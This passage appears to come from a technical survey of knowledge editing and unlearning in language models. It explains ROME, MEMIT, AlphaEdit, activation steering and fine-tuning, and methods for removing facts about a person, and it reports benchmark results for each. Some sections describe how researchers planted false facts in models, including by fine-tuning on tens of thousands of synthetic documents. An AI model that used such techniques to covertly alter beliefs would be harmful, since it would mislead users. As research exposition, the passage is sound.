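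Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, when they compared five editing methods in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. Facts that should have stayed the same changed more often when their keys were closer to the edited fact's key. This is only a correlation, but the formula predicts it. Their own method plans the new values for an edit and its related facts together, limits the change more tightly where protected keys are close, and skips the edit if the planned values don't produce the intended answers.

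### Finding the key and the new value

The activations at the end of "Obama" vary with the text before it, so Meng and colleagues average them over about 50 short random prefixes to get $k$.

The new value is harder to find, because it has to be a vector that later layers will turn into the right name. The researchers search for it by optimization. They replace the layer's output at the end of Obama's name with a trial vector $z$, keep all the weights fixed, and adjust $z$ by gradient descent to minimize

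$$L(z) = -\log P_z(\text{new answer} \mid \text{question}) + D_{\text{KL}}(P_z \,\Vert\, P)$$

The first term is small when the model gives the new answer, on average over the random beginnings. The second is small when the model's predictions after "Barack Obama is a" are similar with and without $z$. This is meant to keep the model describing Obama as a politician. The formula does not directly protect his birthplace or his daughters' names. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) gives typical settings for a later, very similar method: at most 25 steps and a limit on how far the vector may move.

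The search accepts any vector that produces the right words, so the vector can change more than the requested fact. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The change carried over to new sentences about Curie, but the model also made up facts to go with it, writing that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit did not change how the model described another physicist, Robert Millikan, whom it called an astronomer both before and after.

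The edit made the false answer more likely than the true one for essentially all of the 7,500 false facts tested from CounterFact, a dataset built for this purpose, and in 96% of rewordings. Each edit works in only one direction, as the reversal curse would suggest.

### Making thousands of edits with MEMIT

ROME changes one fact at a time, and its formula includes nothing to protect earlier edits. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied it repeatedly to GPT-J, it worked well for 10 edits and began to deteriorate at 32. Their alternative, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* and called MEMIT, calculates all the edits together. If the columns of $K_1$ are the keys to edit and the columns of $R$ are the changes wanted in their values, the weights gain

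$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over a sample of ordinary text, multiplied by $\lambda$, which sets the weight given to existing knowledge. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME and MEMIT have the same goal, but ROME requires the new value to be exact while MEMIT only minimizes the error. In the two-unit example with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT would make 50% of the requested change to Obama's output and 30% of it to the other person's. The edit is smaller, but the ratio between the two changes is the same.

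MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, so that no single matrix has to change much. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8. It first finds the vector the model should have at the end of the name after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this one, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. After each step, the method recalculates the keys, because changing one layer alters the input to those above it.

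After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more likely than the true one for 98.9% of the facts. For ROME, the figure was 50.2%, about what a badly damaged model would get by chance. With only a few edits, ROME handled rewordings better than MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues attribute to ROME's exact constraint. Every method they tested had trouble changing which sport an athlete plays.

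### Avoiding protected keys with AlphaEdit

MEMIT can make many edits at once, but the model still deteriorates when edits are made one after another, as *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found with GPT-J. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this by restricting weight changes to directions that protected keys don't use.

They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and calculate the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how much the protected keys use it. AlphaEdit keeps only the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01. If these are the columns of $\hat U$, then $P = \hat U\hat U^\top$ projects any vector onto them, and the edit becomes

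$$\Delta = RK_1^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits. Compared with MEMIT, the projection replaces the compromise with existing knowledge, and the term with $K_p$ discourages changes to facts that the editor has already changed.

In the two-unit example, protecting the second person's key leaves only the direction (0.8, −0.6) for the edit. The table shows how much of the requested change reaches each person's output in a single layer.

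| Edit | Obama (1, 0) | Second person (0.6, 0.8) | Third person (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, $C$ is the identity | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| ROME, $C$ from the first two keys | 100% | 0% | −75% |
| MEMIT, $C_0$ is the identity | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit, second key protected | 39% | 0% | −29% |

AlphaEdit leaves the second person unchanged but affects the third, whose key was not on the protected list. Adding the third key to the list would leave no direction free, making the edit impossible. The same would happen if the list included Obama's own key. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues use a cutoff, which makes the protection approximate. The projection also can't separate Obama's wife from his birthplace when both depend on the same key.

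After 2,000 edits in successive batches, Llama 3 8B rated the new answer as more likely than the true one 98.9% of the time with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's figure but found that the rate dropped to about 49% at 5,000 edits in all four models they tested. GPT-J's rate was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, which would be unexpected if the model had lost its earlier edits, so part of the drop may be due to a fault in the test.

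Suresh and Hariharan also found that AlphaEdit failed on Gemma-2, a newer model from Google. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, and they suspect this breaks the method's assumption that the output is added unchanged.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

In GPT-J, causal tracing barely predicted how well an edit would work at a given layer, though edits should work best at the layer tracing identifies if that layer stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that the model knew. For each fact, they measured how much restoring a layer's MLP outputs helped recover the fact in causal tracing, and compared this with how well ROME worked at that layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice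 of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at that last layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, with other measures of success, and when they tried to erase a fact instead of replacing it. In all these tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

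Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added. Suppose layers 4 to 9 together add 6 to the score of "Michelle". An edit in layer 15 that adds 10 to another name's score would change the answer, but the earlier layers would still add 6 to "Michelle". *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. When prompts cast doubt on an edited fact, ROME's new answer survived 36% of the time in one test with GPT-2 XL and 7% in another. It would probably have survived more often if the edit had erased the old fact.

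In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) raise a broader problem with using successful edits to infer where a model stores information. They studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model, where earlier researchers had identified 16 attention heads that seemed to control it. With a simple intervention, those heads worked much better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible intervention at each location, 16 random heads often worked as well as the original 16. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were each as effective as retraining the whole model. Truthfulness differs from a fact about a person, but the same problem applies to ROME, which also optimizes its intervention. If a search can find a vector that works almost anywhere, finding one in a particular layer is weak evidence of what that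 layer stored.

Given these results, a causal trace of a fact is a poor guide to which layer to edit, and a successful edit doesn't confirm that the trace was right. Meng and colleagues had treated a successful edit as confirmation in 2022, when they presented ROME's success as evidence that middle MLP layers store facts.

The results are compatible with some layers mattering more than others for recall. When Meng and colleagues held the MLP outputs in their corrupted state, restoring earlier vectors no longer helped. When Geva and colleagues zeroed early MLP outputs in GPT-2, the model lost most of a subject's associations. Neither test involved an edit. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal what these layers do at the end of a name, and that ROME works better on average at that position than at others.

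Tracing and editing can also point to similar layers on average, even when they point to different layers for individual facts. In GPT-2 XL, edits generalized best around layer 18, near the layers where tracing effects peaked. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a similar overlap in models that fill in hidden words in any order. The best place to edit was an early or middle MLP layer at the last token of the name, close to but not exactly where the tracing effects were largest.

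### How newer methods choose a layer

Editing may not require locating each fact separately. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tried every layer for every fact, then compared the best layer for each fact with a single fixed layer used for the whole test set. In GPT-2 XL, the fixed layer scored 98.7% on CounterFact, against 100% for the best layer per fact. On a harder set based on Wikipedia biographies, it scored 82.6%, against 89.0% for the best layer per fact and 68.9% for a layer chosen by tracing. Datta and colleagues also developed a faster way to find a good fixed layer, which uses gradients and requires no edits.

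Other recent papers differ in how they choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to choose a range of layers, and reports that the peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) edits the layer that responds most strongly to the fact and its two neighbors. In models that process speech, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that layers and words with stronger tracing effects also gave better edits. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) got slightly better results on most measures by editing traced layers than by always editing the last three. The last two papers compare average results for a few groups of layers, so they don't contradict what Hase and colleagues found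 for individual facts.

An edit can fail even at the right layer. Park and Jo found that edits to masked diffusion models worked for one-token answers but often failed for longer ones, which would include most people's full names. The usual search for $v$ starts with every token of the answer hidden, but the model fills them in over several steps and has to continue from a partly completed name. Including partly completed answers in the search fixed much of the problem.

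### Steering activations instead of changing weights

Some methods leave the weights alone and change the activations each time the model processes a relevant question. Yona and colleagues did this when they added a learned vector at the end of Obama's name. SAKE, which Scialanga and others introduced in 2025, uses a more general transformation. It collects the model's final-layer vectors for prompts about the original fact and for prompts that lead to the desired answer. It then fits a map

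$$m(h) = Ah + b$$

that makes the first set of vectors resemble the second. A separate detector decides whether a prompt concerns the edited fact, and the map is applied only if it does.

Cao, Wang and Schütze developed a related method, MEGA, after examining how successful edits change a model. They measured how much each layer contributed to the old and new answers in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, before and after edits with ROME, MEMIT and two other methods. Attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to the new answer, even when the edit had changed an earlier MLP layer. MEGA therefore transforms the attention outputs and the residual stream across a range of those layers. It first compresses the activations to 512 dimensions, which made the results more stable.

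In a test of 120 edits to GPT-2 XL, the model edited with MEGA gave the new answer 99% of the time, and 93% of the time when the prompt was reworded, compared with 100% and 80% for ROME. The MEGA-edited model also kept the new answer in every prompt that cast doubt on it. But the best range of layers differed between models and test sets, and the reported scores are for the best configurations. On a second test set, about facts related to the edited one, MEGA did better than ROME overall in GPT-2 XL and worse in Llama 2 7B.

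Steering is easy to undo, and when the detector doesn't respond, the model behaves as it did before. These properties are also its main weaknesses as a way of changing what a model knows. If the detector responds to "Barack Obama" but not to "the 44th president", the model will still name Michelle. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also run the model without the detector and get the original answer.

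## Tests of what else changes after an edit

Editing a model's weights usually produces the new answer to the question the editor had in mind. But the edit often fails to update facts that follow from the change, and it sometimes alters other facts about the same person that should stay the same. Test scores also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question and how many edits the model has already had.

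### Efficacy, generalization and specificity

Suppose an editor gives the musician Prince a false sibling, an unrelated person called Nicholas Carminowe. Researchers normally score such an edit on three measures:

| Measure | Sample prompt | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "Prince's sibling is" | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Generalization | "Who is the brother of the singer Prince?" | Nicholas Carminowe |
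| Specificity | "Michael Jackson's sibling is" | Janet Jackson, or another real sibling |

CounterFact tests specificity with prompts about other people who originally had the same answer as the edited person. For instance, after an edit that changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the prompts are about other physicists.

Papers also differ in what they count as giving an answer. Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires the new answer to be the most likely of all, and Park and Jo score the text the model writes. If an edited model gives the old answer, Prince's real sister Tyka Nelson, a probability of 2%, the new answer, Carminowe, 3%, and "unknown" 40%, the edit passes the first test and fails the other two.

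Specificity scores should be compared with the model's score before the edit, because a model that could not name Michael Jackson's siblings beforehand will fail that question even if the edit did no damage. In tests by Park and Jo, the diffusion model LLaDA answered 17.7% of the specificity questions correctly before any edits. It scored between 17.4% and 19.2% after 500 to 2,000 edits, so editing did not cause the low scores.

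### Facts that should follow from an edit

If Prince has a new sibling, several other answers should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests six things:

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
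| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson? | Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

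The first question reverses the edited fact, which the reversal curse already makes difficult. The last requires a judgment, because Cohen and colleagues expect Prince's mother to stay the same, but one of the logical rules they describe would imply that he has the same mother as his new sibling. A false fact can often be made consistent with everything else in more than one way, and a benchmark's designers have to choose one.

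### Results on RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. MEND trains a second network to turn ordinary training steps into more targeted edits. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%, even though they included only edits that had produced the new answer and only questions that the model could answer correctly before the edit.

Even these averages make the editing methods look better than they are, because two of the six criteria are easy. When MEMIT edited facts about popular subjects in GPT-2 XL, the model scored 100% on both aliases and preservation, which raised its average to 49.6%. It averaged 24% on the other four criteria, including only 6.7% on logical generalization.

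In 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model avoided answering in 45% of cases, for instance by writing "unknown", and gave its original answer in only 20.5%. In the rest, its answer was wrong or irrelevant. An edit that changes who Prince's sibling is may therefore leave the model unable to give a useful answer about the sibling's profession.

Three papers from 2026 used the popular subjects from the same benchmark with newer methods or models. Huang and colleagues developed the JNO method to plan an edit together with its related facts.

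| Source | Model and method | Edits that worked | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Aliases | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Jo | Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 44% | 19% | 45% | 100% | 65% |
| Park and Jo | Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 99% | 6% | 39% | 100% | 41% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, ROME | 99% | – | 20% | 73% | 53% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 98% | – | 18% | 79% | 41% |
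| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 99.2% | 60.5% | – | 62.6% | 55.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, JNO | 96.2% | 72.1% | – | 73.3% | 72.4% |

Park and Jo scored related facts only when the edit itself had worked, so their figures for Llama 3 cover fewer than half of the 100 edits they attempted. Huang and colleagues included all 839 of their edits, even those that failed. But for every method they also edited related facts that should follow from the main one, so their high scores for logical generalization are weak evidence of how far a single edit spreads by itself.

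They analyzed five methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same also changed.

In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) made 100 edits, restoring the original weights after each, and scored the models' written answers. Qwen2.5-7B got 14.5% with ROME and 16.8% with AlphaEdit, against 15.2% with no edit. An unedited model gets credit for the facts that should stay the same, so ROME probably lost at least as much on some questions as it gained on others.

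### Famous people, repeated edits and shared names

An edit to a well-known subject has more consequences that a model can get wrong. The popular subjects in RippleEdits average 115 facts each in Wikidata, compared with 13 for the randomly chosen ones. When Cohen and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME, it scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Across methods, though, models were better at keeping other correct answers, such as Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling, when the subject was popular.

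The comparison includes subjects other than people, and it probably understates how hard it is to edit facts about an obscure person. The researchers removed questions that GPT-J couldn't answer before the edit, which left 76% of the questions about popular subjects but only 34% of those about random ones. The results for obscure subjects therefore cover only the minority of facts about them that the model already knew.

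Several edits to one person can also interfere with one another. If a batch changes both Prince's sibling and his birthplace, MEMIT has two target values for the same key, and its least-squares update moves the output for that key toward their average. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method for editing many facts about one subject. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 67.3% overall after 20 consecutive edits and 59.2% after 40.

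Because of how ROME works, a shared name creates a different risk. In a sentence that begins "Prince William's brother is", the model processes "Prince" before it reaches "William", so the edited layer gets almost the same key at "Prince" as it would for the musician and adds the new value there too. The model may then name Carminowe as William's brother, depending on how heavily later layers rely on the vector at "Prince" rather than the one at "William". RippleEdits would not detect this error because it doesn't check unrelated people.

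### When the model has to write the answer

Editing papers often report success rates of around 96%, but Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found an average of 38.5% when they edited Llama-2-7b-chat to correct its own mistakes and then let it answer normally. ROME's edits worked 58.5% of the time and MEMIT's 55.2%. The questions came from standard question-answering datasets and included "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (Horacio Coppola).

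Much of the gap comes from a practice called teacher forcing, in which researchers supply the correct earlier tokens of an answer while the model predicts the next one. Suppose Carminowe's name has five tokens, and the edited model gets the first one wrong. With teacher forcing, it receives the correct first token before it predicts the second. If it gets the other four right, it scores 80%. Without teacher forcing, it would have continued from its own first token and probably named somebody else.

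Yang and colleagues measured this and three other differences on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. Each row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. WISE stores edits in a separate memory, which it uses or bypasses depending on the question.

| Test conditions | ROME | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, teacher forcing, credit for each matching token | 98.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
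| Task instructions before the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Another language model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop writing | 55.6% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

The last change has the largest effect. The usual tests cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides whatever the model writes next. In one case, the edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, then kept repeating his name. In other cases, it added false statements. The final row therefore combines two problems, since a model that repeats the right name has learned the fact but fails to end its answer.

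Even in these stricter tests, single edits did little harm to the model's answers to unrelated questions, so the main problem with a single edit is getting it to work properly.

### Damage from many edits

When a model is edited repeatedly, ROME breaks down first. In Singh's tests, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had lost all their earlier ROME edits by the 25th edit, and their scores on unrelated facts had fallen to zero. After 1,000 consecutive edits with either ROME or MEMIT in tests by Yang and colleagues, none of the three models answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. GRACE, which keeps its edits outside the original weights, left unrelated answers intact but produced the new answers only about 2% of the time.

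New edits damage earlier ones and make the model harder to edit. Yang and colleagues showed both effects by using MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama 3 8B in five batches. The first batch's success rate started high but fell sharply as they added more batches, and each later batch worked less well than the one before.

Liu and colleagues made as many as 10,000 edits, one at a time. In Llama 3 8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits, and the model became less accurate both on the edited facts and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. Making all 10,000 edits in a single batch caused no such collapse.

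To explain the difference, they calculated how far the weights can drift after $t$ edits in the worst case. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, as with MEMIT, the limit grows in proportion to $t$. Methods such as AlphaEdit also protect the keys of earlier edits. As that list grows, it shrinks the largest possible change from each new edit to roughly $1/t$ of its original size. The total is then limited by

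$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{t} \le 1 + \log t$$

times a constant, which still grows, though much more slowly. The calculation assumes that the keys and the requested changes stay within fixed limits, and this stops being true once a model is close to collapse.

Their own method has a limit that does not grow with $t$. After every edit, it sets the weights to what they would have been if MEMIT had made all the edits so far in one batch. It needs the original weights and a running total calculated from the keys, but not a list of past edits. After 10,000 edits, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer to 91.3% of the CounterFact questions. It scored 70.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits.

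The same model gave the new answer to only 49.0% of reworded questions. Its specificity score also fell from 11.3% after 1,000 edits to 8.8% after 10,000. Specificity may be low partly because the model never knew some of the facts, as with LLaDA, but the decline suggests that the edits kept damaging its knowledge of other facts even while its general ability held up.

Other recent methods also work for more edits than MEMIT. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports better general ability than AlphaEdit over 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, made in batches of 100. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only stored vectors for short sequences of words, and kept over 96% of the model's average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, after as many as 5,000 edits, its edits carry over to new contexts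 better than those of earlier methods when the model writes its own answers.

### Putting the correction in the prompt

An editor can also leave the weights unchanged and add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been Prince's sibling." This approach got the best results in the original RippleEdits study, beating ROME by an average of 29 percentage points in LLaMA and more than 10 in GPT-NeoX. Singh found a similar advantage when a search system supplied the correction. GPT-J scored 39.6%, compared with 14.1% using AlphaEdit, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.8%, compared with 16.8%.

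Cao and colleagues got a very different result with IKE, which puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt. Llama 2 7B gave the new answer 93% of the time, but only 5% when the question used an alias. It got facts such as the sibling's profession right in 6% of cases. It also kept 86% of the facts that should have stayed the same, far more than with ROME. The model seems to have used the correction only when the question's wording closely matched it, perhaps because of the examples.

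A prompt also has less effect when someone challenges the claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false statements, including that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. With a persuasive prompt, the model used them in practical tasks and in reasoning about their consequences. But it often abandoned the false statements when a second model argued against them or the researchers told it to rely on common sense.

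A system that stores thousands of corrections must also determine which ones apply to a question. Common benchmarks barely test this. Singh tried every available action on 1,689 questions from three of these benchmarks and found none where the system had to ignore the stored corrections to answer correctly. Every question asked about an edited fact. A system that wrongly applied an edit about Prince's sibling to questions about Prince William could therefore get a perfect score.

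### Ordinary fine-tuning

Several of the researchers behind the *Mirage* study argue that editing research, which long treated fine-tuning as a weak alternative, usually tested it unfairly. According to *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), editing papers trained a model on one fact until the model had memorized it, then moved on to the next. Trained this way on 1,000 facts in five groups, Llama 3 8B ended up with 51% of the first group correct and 96% of the last. When it was trained on all the facts in repeated passes, as in normal training, it got 97% to 99% of every group right.

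Training almost any layer produced the new answers, which is further evidence that a successful edit doesn't show where a model stores a fact. Changing a single matrix in a late layer generally did the least damage to general ability. Using this approach, Yang and colleagues made 100,000 edits without losing general ability, and did the same in other tests on models with up to 72 billion parameters. But if new facts keep arriving, the method requires retraining on the whole accumulated set.

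Park and Jo fine-tuned LLaDA on 500 facts while limiting how far its weights could move. The model then gave the new answer 99% of the time to the original question, but only 28% of the time when they reworded it. With MEMIT, the rates were 91% and 56%. Similarly, a model trained on invented biographies could recite them but not use them until it had trained on several versions of each.

More varied training text does seem to help. For each of 24 false statements, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that supported the statement. In most cases, the model used the new information in related tasks and kept to it when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly on both. But statements that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were less robust. The training also made the model bring up the new fact in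 answer to unrelated questions, until the researchers marked the synthetic documents with a special tag and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Changing one fact about Prince this way would mean producing 40,000 documents, which is much more work than using ROME.

Fine-tuning can also undo earlier edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that later training on unrelated data usually weakened edits, and that models with more edits lost a larger share of them. A company that edits a fact about someone and then continues to train the model would have to test the edit again.

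### How far to trust an edit

A single edit can reliably change a model's answer to one question, but not what the model can say about a person. With ROME, the new answer persists in normal use perhaps 55% to 70% of the time, and related facts often don't update to match. Facts about unrelated people mostly stay the same after a single edit, but other facts about the same person are at risk of changing.

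Making thousands of edits in sequence with ROME or MEMIT ruins a model. The best methods from 2025 and 2026 keep the model's general ability intact, but the specificity scores suggest that they still change facts other than the ones being edited. For a single correction, adding a sentence to the prompt is usually better if the editor controls the prompt. If the change has to be in the weights, fine-tuning on varied text has the strongest evidence behind it.

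## Removing everything a language model knows about a person

Unlearning is further training or editing meant to remove a body of knowledge from a model, in this case everything about one person. Current methods can stop a language model from giving many of its usual answers about someone, but they tend to make it worse at answering questions about other people. When researchers have looked for the missing information, they have often found it still in the model.

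### Why a person is harder to remove than a fact

Changing who a model thinks Barack Obama's wife is means editing one fact. Removing Obama entirely means dealing with hundreds of facts, often in both directions, such as from Obama to his wife and from her to him. Some of these are also facts about other people, such as Joe Biden, so an editor has to either damage what the model knows about those people or leave in place facts that can help the model recover the rest. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model can often recover a forgotten fact by reasoning from related ones. For example, it might work out who Obama's wife is from what it knows about his daughters' mother.

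The editor also doesn't know exactly what there is to remove. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confess What You Know* that people who want their information deleted can list the facts they care about, but can't see which of those facts the model has memorized or what else it has memorized about them.

There is also usually nothing to compare the result with. The ideal comparison is a model trained on the same data with the person removed. Training one for every request would cost far too much, and for Obama it isn't even clear which documents to leave out.

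TOFU, which Maini and others introduced in 2024, avoids this problem by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. For comparison, they fine-tune a second model on only the authors to be kept. The main score, forget quality, comes from a statistical test of whether the two models respond differently to questions about the forgotten authors. *Co-LMLM* (2026) counts a p-value above 0.05 as effective forgetting, though this only means the test did not detect a difference.

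### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights $\theta$ to lower its loss $L$, which for a question is the negative log of the probability of the right answer. Gradient ascent does the reverse. Given a set $F$ of questions and answers to forget, each step of size $\eta$ moves the weights in the direction that raises their average loss:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_F(\theta)$$

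Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. In ordinary training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so training slows down as the model becomes more certain. In gradient ascent, the push gets stronger as $p$ falls, and the loss has no upper limit. In *PPU-Bench*, Guang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to make Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, forget 30% of the 500 public figures in their benchmark. The model's score on a general test of image understanding fell from 90% to almost zero.

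Most researchers therefore also train the model normally on a retain set, which contains text it should still handle well. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, minimizes the loss on the retain set minus the loss on $F$.

Some of the damage comes from penalizing words that have nothing to do with the person. In "Obama was born in Hawaii", the model still needs "was born in" for sentences about other people. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) addresses this by learning a weight for each token during unlearning. Tokens get a high weight if the model can forget them without doing worse on the retain set.

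The damage to other knowledge depends on how much the gradients overlap. Kim and colleagues show that one step on $F$ changes the loss on any other set $D$ by approximately

$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta\, g_F \cdot g_D$$

where $g_F$ and $g_D$ are the gradients of the two losses. If these are perpendicular, the step leaves $D$ alone. To see what happens when a request doesn't match what the model has memorized, they taught a model ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors and used gradient ascent to remove five. In a second run, they also "removed" five facts about each author that the model had never learned. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer after 60 steps.

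| Facts | Before | Five known facts removed | Five unknown facts added to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested and known | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known facts about the same authors, not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The model's knowledge of the unrequested facts about an author declined only slightly more than its knowledge of other authors, so removing several facts about a person evidently does little to remove the rest. Adding the unknown facts barely helped remove the requested ones but did much more damage elsewhere, because their gradients overlapped broadly with those of the retain set. The extra damage was smaller in the text the model wrote, where word overlap with the right answers about other authors was 0.640 without the unknown facts and 0.609 with them.

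Kim and colleagues propose listing the claims a model makes about a person before trying to remove anything. Their method breaks the model's answers into single claims, asks follow-up questions about each, and keeps the claims that the model repeats consistently. The list can include false claims, which is useful if the aim is to stop the model from repeating them. But because the questions start from the person's name, the list could miss facts that the model can link to the person only when the prompt gives the fact and asks for the name.

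### Preference losses

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model to prefer one response to another. For unlearning, the preferred response is usually a refusal such as "I don't know", and the rejected one is the true answer. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, keeps only the penalty on the true answer. If $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, the loss is

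$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. Its gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1 + r^{\beta})$. This factor is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer has 1% of its original probability, so NPO slows down as it succeeds.

NPO does not specify what the model should say instead of the true answer. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model forget the events around Britney Spears's conservatorship. When asked about an incident in 2007, models trained with NPO and GradDiff made up damaging stories about her. Peleg and colleagues consider this ethically and legally unacceptable and prefer methods that teach the model to refuse. However, a model can learn to refuse without losing any of the information.

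### Changing internal representations

Other methods target the model's activations. RMU, which Li and others introduced in 2024, picks a layer and a random direction $u$, then trains the model to minimize

$$\lVert h(x_F) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_R) - h_0(x_R) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the layer's output in the new model and $h_0$ its output in the original. The first term pushes the activations for text to be forgotten, $x_F$, toward a meaningless vector of length $c$. The second keeps the activations for other text, $x_R$, as they were, and $\alpha$ sets how much that matters. Later layers then receive nothing useful when someone asks about the forgotten subject. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal note from 2024, describes the effect as flooding the residual stream with "junk", and reports a simple way to clear most of it.

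How well RMU works also depends heavily on how someone asks the question. Peleg and colleagues wrote 25 facts about a topic as direct questions ("How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?"), reverse questions that give the fact and ask for the topic, and indirect questions that identify the topic only through clues. Each question had 15 wordings, and a fact counted as forgotten only if none of them produced the answer. This test is strict because if each wording had an independent 5% chance of revealing a fact, at least one of the 15 would reveal it 54% of the time.

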